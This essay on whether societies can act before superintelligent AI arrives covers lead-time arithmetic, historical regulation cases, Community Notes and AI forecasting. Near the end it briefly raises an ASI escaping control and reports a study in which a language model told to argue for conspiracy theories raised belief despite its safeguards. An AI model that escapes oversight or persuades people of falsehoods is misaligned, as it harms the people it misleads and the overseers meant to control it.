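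To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

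People and institutions don't speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century at its normal length, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A law that takes two years to pass would still take two years, but in that time the world would go through twenty years of technological change at the old pace, and the law could end up regulating the wrong thing.

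Some problems can wait, because a superintelligence that shared human aims could help to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that others can't, either because they will arrive before such a system does or because their solutions are possible only beforehand. Those solutions include agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win, since the winner would have little reason to sign one later. People must also decide whether to delay or redirect superintelligence before the first one is built, so they can't rely on one to help them decide.

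Their advice is mostly about preparation. Governments could remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI. Developers could build and test tools for negotiation and decision-making now, so that people already use them widely when the pace picks up. These steps make it quicker to do what is needed in the time available, but they don't extend that time.

### Lead time against the window

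An improvement arrives in time only if its lead time, L, is shorter than the time window, T. Nobody knows T, so the useful quantity is the probability that T exceeds L.

For illustration, suppose that ASI has a 25% chance of arriving within 2 years, 50% within 5 and 75% within 12, and that an improvement must be finished before ASI arrives to help. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about a 33% chance that ASI arrives within 3 years and 54% within 6. So an improvement that takes 3 years has about a 67% chance of being finished in time, and one that takes 6 years has about a 46% chance.

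| Lead time | Window closes when ASI arrives | Window closes a year before ASI | ASI arrives a year later than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| 6 years | 46% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 years | 32% | 29% | 36% |

These numbers aren't a forecast, but they give a ten-year reform nearly a one in three chance of being finished in time, so a likely short window isn't a reason to abandon everything slow. Saving a year helps fast projects more than slow ones. Each year cut from the lead time adds about eight percentage points to the chance of finishing in time when the lead time is between two and five years, but fewer than four when it is between five and twelve.

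An early delay may also pay for later ones. Suppose that a first success delays ASI by d years, and that society uses each year gained to win r further years. The total delay is

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r).

If d is one year and r is 0.5, the total is 2 years. If r is 0.9, it is 10 years. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, because society gains time at least as fast as it uses it up. The arithmetic is similar for self-improving AI, where a feedback loop also fades below a certain strength and sustains itself above it.

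The ten-year figure is fragile because it depends on many rounds of delay and on the exact value of r. With r at 0.9, the first three rounds produce only 2.7 years of delay, and it takes seven rounds to get past five. If r were 0.8, the total would be 5 years instead of 10. People would have to keep succeeding, probably against developers who were finding ways around the restrictions.

The model leaves out a good deal:

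- Being on time isn't the same as working. If only one in five timely improvements would actually change the outcome, the 46% chance for a six-year project becomes a 9% chance of success.
- L and T aren't independent. More capable AI may bring ASI closer and also help people to reform institutions faster, and a frightening event could shorten the lead time by making politicians act. But very rapid change could also overwhelm the officials who have to carry out the reforms.
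- There isn't one window. A reform that comes too late to influence how developers design ASI might still affect who controls it.
- Delays can shrink. If a pause backfired in one of the ways Bostrom listed, r could even be negative.

### Is three years too short?

In the example, ASI has a one in three chance of arriving within three years. One objection to the whole strategy is that large institutions rarely change that quickly. A government might need most of those three years just to pass a law and set up a regulator, leaving the regulator little time to act. An international agreement would usually take longer.

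In the discussion of *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a commenter raised a version of this objection, that AI good enough to improve collective judgment would have to become cheap and widely available before it was too late. Raymond Douglas replied that people could already get much more out of existing models than they do. Tasks that need nearly everyone to have a model might require nothing better than Claude 4, which Anthropic has since surpassed. Tasks that might need stronger AI, such as international coordination and oversight of AI companies, need comparatively few adopters.

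This is a good answer as far as the technology is concerned, and falling prices strengthen it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall by at least a factor of four each year, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $16 or less in three years. That could happen even if the best models stopped improving.

It is less convincing about adoption. Another commenter said that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to do far more for coordination and sensible decisions than it has. Douglas agreed that people are still a very long way from making full use of it. But if the internet is still underused after several decades, the underuse of AI may be as much a sign that adoption takes a long time as an opportunity. Needing only a few adopters doesn't guarantee speed either, because the most important ones include the leaders of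 rival companies and states.

Douglas sees some advantages over the internet case. Control of AI is highly concentrated, and the average head of a leading AI company is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction, whereas the average head of a social media company may be content to make something harmful. People could also try out weaker coordination tools now, so that adopting better versions would be a smaller step and most of the lead time would be over before the stronger AI arrived.

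Douglas accepts that the approach fails if AI reaches superintelligence very quickly, but thinks it might work on current trends if people move fast enough on everything else. That exchange came before METR's findings at Anthropic. If Cotra's naive extrapolation proved right, there would be time to use tools and agreements that were nearly ready, but almost none to build new institutions.

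## How fast institutions and norms have changed before

Some binding rules took decades of campaigning, while governments imposed others within weeks. The table gives dates for six efforts that produced binding rules, one that failed outright and one that stalled for about twenty years.

| Case | First warning | Organised demand | Binding rule | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 1783: Quaker petition to Parliament | 1787: London abolition committee | 1807: Abolition Act | From 1808: legal British trade ends |
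| Nuclear tests in the air | March 1954: fallout from the Bravo test | April 1954: India's call for a halt | October 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty in force | Mid-1960s: fallout declines |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | June 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | 1974–75: calls to ban aerosol sprays | September 1987: Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) | Late 1990s: chlorine in the upper air starts to fall |
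| Recombinant DNA | September 1973: scientists' letter | July 1974: call for a pause | June 1976: US guidelines | From 1974: the pause holds |
| COVID-19 | December 2019: reports from Wuhan | January 2020: WHO declares an emergency | January–March 2020: lockdowns | Weeks later: infections fall |
| EU AI Act | April 2019: expert group's ethics guidelines | October 2020: request from EU leaders | August 2024: Act in force | Too early to tell; full effect due August 2028 |
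| Baruch Plan | June 1945: Franck Report | June 1946: plan reaches the UN | None | August 1949: first Soviet bomb |
| DNA synthesis screening | 2002: synthetic poliovirus | 2004: George Church's proposal | 2024: US funding condition, since replaced | Too early to tell; full force due October 2027 |

The time from first warning to binding rule ranges from a few weeks for COVID-19 to 24 years for the slave trade. These figures are rough because they depend on which event counts as the first warning. The 24 years start with the Quakers' petition to Parliament, but Quakers had condemned slave trading long before that, and counting from the founding of the London committee gives the more familiar figure of 20 years. The table also can't be used to estimate the odds of success, because it lists famous cases and most failed campaigns are forgotten.

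### Why some changes took decades

In May 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. They quickly won over the public. In 1788 Parliament limited the number of captives a ship could carry, and in 1792 it received 519 petitions against the trade. That year the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, by 1796.

The House of Lords stalled the measure. War with revolutionary France and the slave uprising in what is now Haiti then made any reform look dangerous, and for several years the committee hardly met. In 1806 the abolitionists got a large share of the trade banned by presenting the ban as a war measure that stopped British ships from supplying rivals' colonies. The Commons passed the full ban the next year by 283 votes to 16. The law changed about fifteen years after public opinion did, though public opinion had taken only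 about five years to shift.

Even then, the ban covered only one country's trade. The Royal Navy tried to suppress the rest, but other nations' ships carried roughly three million more captives across the Atlantic before the trade ended in the 1860s.

The nuclear test ban took nine years, mostly because of an argument over how to detect cheating. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks of the explosion, but the nuclear powers didn't open dedicated talks until 1958. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but couldn't reliably tell underground ones from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet soil, which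 the Soviet Union regarded as spying. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three.

The Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders more eager for a deal. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in under two weeks. Fallout declined, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty redirected testing but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

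Resistance from manufacturers and doubts about the science caused most of the delay in protecting the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European producers resisted international limits. A 1985 convention committed governments to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, publicly supported international controls.

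The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but it let them tighten the limits as the evidence improved. Within five years they had agreed on an almost complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. This precedent is encouraging when time is short, because a weak rule that can be strengthened later is usually quicker to agree on than a strong one.

### Why some changes took weeks or months

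Alarm over recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, led to rules in under three years. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that set rules for containment. The guidelines also called on research institutions to set up oversight committees (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

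Several things made this pause unusually easy. The scientists raising the alarm were among those who would have to stop, the field was small, and much of it depended on NIH money. The pause covered only some experiments, and everyone expected it to end. Hardly anyone stood to make a fortune by ignoring it, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. There are also few leading AI companies, but their investors expect a return and each company fears that another will get ahead.

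Governments acted much faster and on a far larger scale in response to COVID-19. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and locked the city down on 23 January. Italy imposed a national lockdown on 9 March, and Britain did so two weeks later. The British government introduced its emergency Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, and it became law six days later.

Governments responded to Covid-19 mostly through institutions they already had. The first lockdown rules in England relied on a public health act from 1984, and officials had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic to work from. Improving the institutions took much longer. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement on handling future pandemics. They adopted one in May 2025 but left the details of how countries would share dangerous pathogens, and the benefits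 of studying them, to a later annex.

A government that wanted to halt an ASI training run next month would have to rely on the legal powers, officials and technical knowledge it already had. Making a society wiser means improving these, and improvement has been slow even after a disaster that killed millions.

### The European Union's AI law

The EU AI Act is a more direct test because it shows how long a large democratic bloc needs to write binding rules for AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, governments and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The process took a little over three years, which is fairly quick for a law that applies in 27 countries.

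The Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and most other rules from August 2026. In June 2026 the Council approved postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. If those dates hold, the Act will take full effect more than seven years after the proposal.

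Much of the later delay came from missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to supply standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. A company that follows the standards can presume it complies with the law, so without them it is not entirely clear what the law requires.

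AI also changed while the legislators were working. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT about nineteen months later, and the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on these models. As of October 2026, the Commission still hadn't requested standards for them and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. The law came close to regulating the wrong thing at the ordinary pace of technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worried that a law might end up doing so if technology moved ten times faster.

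The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The EU acted early and had to amend its AI law before most of it applied. But a law that legislators can amend is a better starting point than no law, because much of the administrative structure is already in place.

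The EU's AI Act was easier to loosen than to pass. The Commission proposed postponing deadlines in the Act in November 2025, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the change's official publication to July 2026. The postponement took eight months, while the Act took more than three years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing dates is simpler than writing a law, but a distant deadline in a statute gives opponents time to move it.

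### A plan that failed and a rule that stalled

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious attempt to control a dangerous technology before rivals had it. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago, warned that using the atomic bomb would set off an arms race. A year later the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the mines, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

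The Soviet Union wanted the Baruch Plan's order reversed, with the bombs destroyed first and controls worked out later. It also objected to inspections and to losing its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council made further progress impossible. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, just over three years after Baruch's speech.

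Historians disagree about whether Stalin, whose bomb programme was already under way, would have accepted any version of Baruch's plan. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, 24 years after the plan was proposed. It did much less than the plan would have done, because it accepted the five existing arsenals.

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus and, if so, whether they have a legitimate reason. Requiring this screening should have been far easier, because one country can do it without a rival's consent and much of the industry is in favour.

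The danger of unscreened DNA orders became public in 2002, when scientists in New York built infectious poliovirus from DNA assembled from commercially available pieces. Epstein and colleagues trace what followed. The geneticist George Church proposed screening all DNA orders in 2004. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory common standards, with federal research money going only to scientists who used compliant suppliers. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, because it was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator.

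The funding condition arrived in April 2024, more than 17 years after the board had recommended it. A year later a new president ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The new policy requires verified screening and carries penalties, but it applies only to people and organisations that receive federal research money.

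The delay was partly technical, because scientists couldn't agree on which sequences counted as dangerous. Expert review of suspicious matches also cost money, while the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, then withdrew it after the industry had argued about it for months. Firms that screened carefully also had to compete with firms that didn't.

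Perhaps more important, nobody had died. The closest thing to a scandal was in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

Acting faster would not necessarily have produced better rules. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine, and the advisory board recommended repeal two years later.

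Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more optimistic. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and another 18 since 2022, and attribute the increase to the pandemic, fear of AI-assisted biological weapons, and industry support. But only four of those 18 were executive orders or funding rules, and the others were mostly bills, reports and letters.

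FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen DNA synthesis. Bills are pending in both houses of Congress, and the EU may adopt a mandate in 2027. If a measure this cheap and popular takes a quarter of a century to become law, agreement among experts and companies isn't enough to produce a binding rule.

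### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who had to agree | Substitute available? | Harm visible? | Breaches detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | One parliament | Partly | Yes, after campaigners publicised it | Mostly, at ports and at sea |
| Nuclear tests | Three rival powers | Underground tests | Yes | In the air, but not reliably underground |
| Ozone | Dozens of states and a few large firms | Yes, increasingly | Through measurements | Yes, by sampling the air |
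| Recombinant DNA | One field and its funders | Safer experiments | No | Partly |
| COVID-19 | Each government separately | Remote work, for some | Yes | Mostly |
| EU AI Act | 27 states and a parliament | AI that complies | Some of it | Partly |
| Baruch Plan | Two rival powers above all | No | Yes, after Hiroshima | Only through intrusive inspection |
| DNA screening | Each country separately | Screened DNA | No | Partly, through test orders |

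Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, but they rule out some simple explanations. Visible harm isn't enough, since the Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima. It isn't always necessary either, since the recombinant DNA pause worked without any known casualties. The number of signatures needed doesn't explain the outcomes by itself, since the Baruch Plan failed despite needing few, and dozens of governments agreed to protect the ozone layer.

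The two agreements that held between rivals or competitors both left a substitute for what they banned and had a way to catch cheats. Generals could test bombs underground, and manufacturers could sell other coolants. Anyone with the right instruments could detect a test in the air or a forbidden gas. When somebody began producing a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere and traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The Baruch Plan offered nothing that could replace the bomb, and nobody could check compliance without inspectors inside the Soviet Union.

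ASI seems to meet the first of these conditions better than the Baruch Plan did. More limited AI might serve as a substitute, as Sourbut suggested, though probably not for the military advantage that governments fear a rival will gain. As with the test ban, some activities are much easier to detect than others. A better algorithm is much easier to hide than a very large data centre. This favours redirection over delay, because rivals have found it easier to agree to do something differently than to agree not to do it.

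### Can a small minority tip a society?

Norms can also change suddenly without an authority ordering it. Some people hope that a small, determined group could change public opinion on ASI this way. The best-known experiment on this kind of change is reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018).

Researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

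The confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25% of the total. On average, only 6% of the other members in those groups were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other members switched, and in some groups nearly everyone did. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

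The researchers had predicted a threshold of about this size, using a model in which people choose whichever name would have worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. For large populations, the model's tipping point is 24.3%. The researchers stress that 25% isn't universal, and that emotional attachment to an old habit could add resistance. When they built a bias towards the old name into the model, the minority needed to be only slightly larger.

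This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but states deciding about ASI are in a very different position. The players in the experiment didn't care which name won, and they did better by switching once enough of the others had. With ASI, a company or state may gain by carrying on while the others stop. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) with a game between two sides. Each side gets 3 points if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only the other side races, and 2 if both do. Each side therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

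Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that picture. They think a race is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better reply after that change alone, so their case depends on a further argument, that each side can influence whether the other races. Persuading a quarter of the players to hold back wouldn't automatically influence whether the rest race, and could leave them with fewer competitors.

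The experiment also gave everyone equal power, while a few leaders and legislators decide about AI. By 1792 the British public and the House of Commons had largely turned against the slave trade, but the House of Lords held out for another fifteen years. A committed minority also doesn't have to be wise. Centola and colleagues mention that people the Chinese government pays to steer conversations on social media could exploit the same effect.

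### Can societies hurry?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that many social processes "are slow and cannot be sped up arbitrarily". Democracies need time to legislate, ideally after wide public discussion, and cultures and institutions need time to adapt to new technology. An AI race leaves less time for both. It also encourages secrecy, which deprives the public of information it needs for that discussion.

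Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim is too pessimistic about legislation, since Britain passed a major law in six days during the pandemic. But the House of Commons saved time by cutting the discussion they consider essential, taking the bill through all its stages in a single day without a vote. Their claim holds up better for the things that make a decision good. Despite the pandemic, the WHO's members did not quickly agree on sharing pathogens, and Europe's standards bodies found no quick way to specify what safe AI requires.

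Most of the apparent speed also came from earlier work. The British government had a draft bill, and the 1963 negotiators had spent five years learning what the other side would accept. Officials could prepare for ASI by drafting laws and testing verification methods before there is any political demand for them. They could then respond to an alarm in much less time than the decades shown in the table.

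This relies on the alarm coming early enough. In a pandemic, governments could see hospitals fill up and close schools a few weeks late, and most of the population would survive despite terrible harm. If the warning is an ASI that has already escaped control, it might come too late for anyone to act on it.

Emergency measures also tend to be temporary. Most of the special powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, when the worst of the pandemic was over. Limits on ASI would have to last until people knew how to build it safely, which could be long after the fear that produced them had faded.

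## Can AI tools improve what societies know and believe?

Emergency laws work best when people notice a danger early and agree that it's real. AI may be able to help them do both sooner. It could check claims, trace rumours to their source and forecast a policy's effects much faster than people can. But the same technology can spread falsehoods and flatter its users, so having these tools doesn't guarantee a better informed society.

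### The case for building tools early

Companies will probably build most useful AI applications eventually. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people worried about catastrophe shouldn't wait for them. The applications it proposes speeding up include tools for forecasting, fact-checking, helping with philosophical questions, negotiating and verifying treaties.

Extra money and talent might bring the most profitable applications forward by only a few weeks or months, because businesses are already building them. Forethought thinks neglected applications could arrive many months or even years sooner. Developers could collect specialised data, such as records of decisions that turned out to be mistakes, or write tests that show whether a tool is improving. They could also design the software and win over users in advance, so that people adopt a tool as soon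 as the underlying AI is good enough.

Building a tool a few months sooner matters most when it changes the order in which technologies arrive. A system that detects new pandemic viruses is far more useful if it's running before AI makes such viruses easy to design. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to software. It has a practical advantage over delay because a small team can build a helpful tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous one often requires wide agreement.

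The argument is weaker for tools that improve public knowledge in general, because they don't have to arrive before a particular rival technology. Under the illustrative odds used earlier for when ASI arrives, cutting three months from a three-year project raises its chance of finishing in time by only about two percentage points. Forethought nevertheless suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on some kind of AI application.

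### What the tools would do

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity's current approach to AI with landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock to see whether there is air. It introduces a series of proposed tools. Two of them, described in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), would help people decide whom and what to believe.

Reliability tracking would give public figures a track record that anyone could look up. The software would:

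1. collect a person's past public statements in a database;
2. pick out specific claims, date them, and sort them into facts, predictions and promises;
3. compare the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did;
4. combine the results into a rating for each type of claim, which readers could open up and inspect.

AI software that rates people on their public statements might show that the head of an AI company is accurate about technology but poor at keeping promises about safety. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. Many public statements are too vague to score cleanly, so the software might average over their plausible meanings. People could also protect their ratings by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes, so the software would have to track that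 too.

Provenance tracing would do something similar for claims. It would split a document into individual claims, follow each one through its citations to the original data, and score the sources along the way, marking them down for conflicts of interest or for citing one another in a circle. A public database would store the results so nobody had to repeat the work. For example, a reader who saw an alarming statistic about AI and jobs could find out in seconds that it came from a small survey and had passed through four newspapers.

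Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to provenance tracing but warns that errors could accumulate. Software that judged each link correctly 95% of the time would get all ten links in a chain right only about 60% of the time.

Most people would never open these records. Goldhaber and Sourbut, in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, accept this but think the tools would still raise standards, since everyone would know that other people's AI assistants could check. Forethought also expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence, because ambitious people do best by being honest when lies are easy to expose.

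That depends on voters and customers punishing liars. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans corrections of false statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. Making corrections easier to produce wouldn't make voters punish the politicians who lie to them.

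### Community Notes

The social network X already runs a system similar to these proposals. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. At first a simple majority decided which notes X would display. On 28 February 2022 X switched to an algorithm that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the months before and after the change and reports less polarisation afterwards.

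Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the mathematics. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's lean × note's lean).

The algorithm infers raters' leanings from patterns in their past ratings, not from stated affiliations, and in practice these leanings match the political left and right fairly closely. It attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared leanings. X displays the note only if the remaining helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other tests.

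Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (lean −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (lean +1) judge two notes, and the average rating and the raters' generosity add up to 0.3.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Simple average | Note's lean | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

Note B scores best on a simple average because most of the raters are on the left. The algorithm attributes the difference between the two sides' ratings to the note's political lean, so B's helpfulness score is too low for the note to be shown.

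Note A must also collect enough ratings. The algorithm in effect starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, so after k real ratings A's score is 0.5 × k / (k + 9). Its score is only 0.34 after 20 ratings and reaches 0.40 after 36. This keeps X from displaying a note just because a few of the writer's friends rated it helpful, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other main test and were waiting for a higher score. A third of them would have qualified if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Many didn't receive enough because raters had moved on within a day or so.

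### How well the notes work

Community Notes seem accurate, at least where the facts are well established. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, as cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

The bigger problems are speed and coverage. Laprevotte reports that X displays only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, gives a median of about six hours, but it counts from when someone writes the note, and a median isn't affected much by notes that arrive extremely late. Professional fact-checkers can be slower still. During the 2022 US midterm elections, they typically published a check four days after a false story first appeared.

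Evidence on whether Community Notes reduce the spread of misinformation appears contradictory. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by about 61%, but *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that another analysis by the same team found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Both results can be right, because a note can slow a post's spread but appear too late to change its total engagement much. If a note halves the spread of a post after 80% of the engagement has already happened, it prevents only 10% of the total. X never displays a note on 91% of the posts that attract a proposed one, so notes would prevent about 1% of the engagement across all these posts. This rough figure would be higher if the most popular posts were more likely to get a note.

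X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025, though people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since then. Their own AI writer produced 52% of the displayed notes in June 2026.

In the best independent test, Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) had an AI write fact-checking notes on X for three months and compared 1,614 of them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a 100-point scale, left-leaning and centrist raters scored the AI's notes about ten points higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters scored them about one point higher. Still, only 13% of the AI's notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human notes, mainly because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. R Street Institute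 found the opposite across the whole system, where 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes appeared. But AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, and it may be easier to write successful notes for those posts.

AI has done less to speed up the verdicts. R Street Institute found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, because both have to wait for volunteers. AI took over much of the writing within a year, but getting people who disagree to endorse the same note still takes about as long as it did before. This counts against the hope that AI will shorten lead times.

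As AI note writers have succeeded, the work has also become concentrated in a few accounts. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The company that runs the platform is now the largest writer of corrections on it, so it has a lot of influence over which errors the volunteers consider.

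The algorithm also measures agreement rather than truth. If one side rejects a correct note, X probably won't display it. Only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics appear, according to R Street Institute. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that the algorithm places every rater on a single line from left to right. People who cared only about a foreign war might build up a moderate record on other subjects and then vote together on that one. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. Meta displays 6% of the notes proposed on its own version and has decided that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

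Community Notes would therefore be most useful for correcting plain errors about AI, such as a fabricated quotation from a bill. It would help much less in judging how dangerous ASI is, especially if opinion on that question split along party lines.

### Forecasting

Many decisions about ASI depend on uncertain future events. *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (Forethought, 2026) describes a possible service for answering questions about the future that would be as easy to use as a search engine. It would turn a vague question into several precise ones, look for similar past cases, estimate probabilities and explain its estimates.

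The usual standard for such a service is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives people and AI models the same questions and scores them by the squared error of their probabilities, so lower is better. For example, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a 72% chance would score about 0.08, and one who always gave it 68% would score about 0.10. Based on the trend, the Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

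By February 2026, Forethought considered AI systems comparable to strong human forecasters. AI has improved quickly since then, so the best systems are probably now about as good as superforecasters on questions of this kind, and may be better.

These are mostly questions that resolve within months and resemble earlier ones. Forethought concedes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. An AI forecaster could usefully estimate whether a bill will pass by June. It has no comparable record for judging whether a new training method will produce a system that nobody can control, and people might not discover a wrong answer in time to correct it.

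Forethought also proposes a tool that would play out a plan hundreds of times, with AI models playing governments and companies and another model deciding what happens. A minister could use it to look for ways a pause in AI development might fail. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the model that decides the outcomes would affect every run. If better foresight requires more computing power, the richest companies and states will have the best foresight, and they may use it to win the race to superintelligent AI.

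### Persuasion works in both directions

A 2024 experiment gave good reason to hope that AI could talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model then argued with them over three rounds, responding to the evidence they had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

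That model is now long out of date, and later work has complicated the finding. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a later model talk with people about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. When told to argue for a theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. Its normal safeguards made little difference. People also liked the model more when it promoted the conspiracy.

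A second, corrective conversation undid the damage, and the model was much less persuasive in arguing for conspiracy theories when researchers told it to use only accurate information. Truth seems to have some advantage here, but only if whoever controls the model requires it to be accurate.

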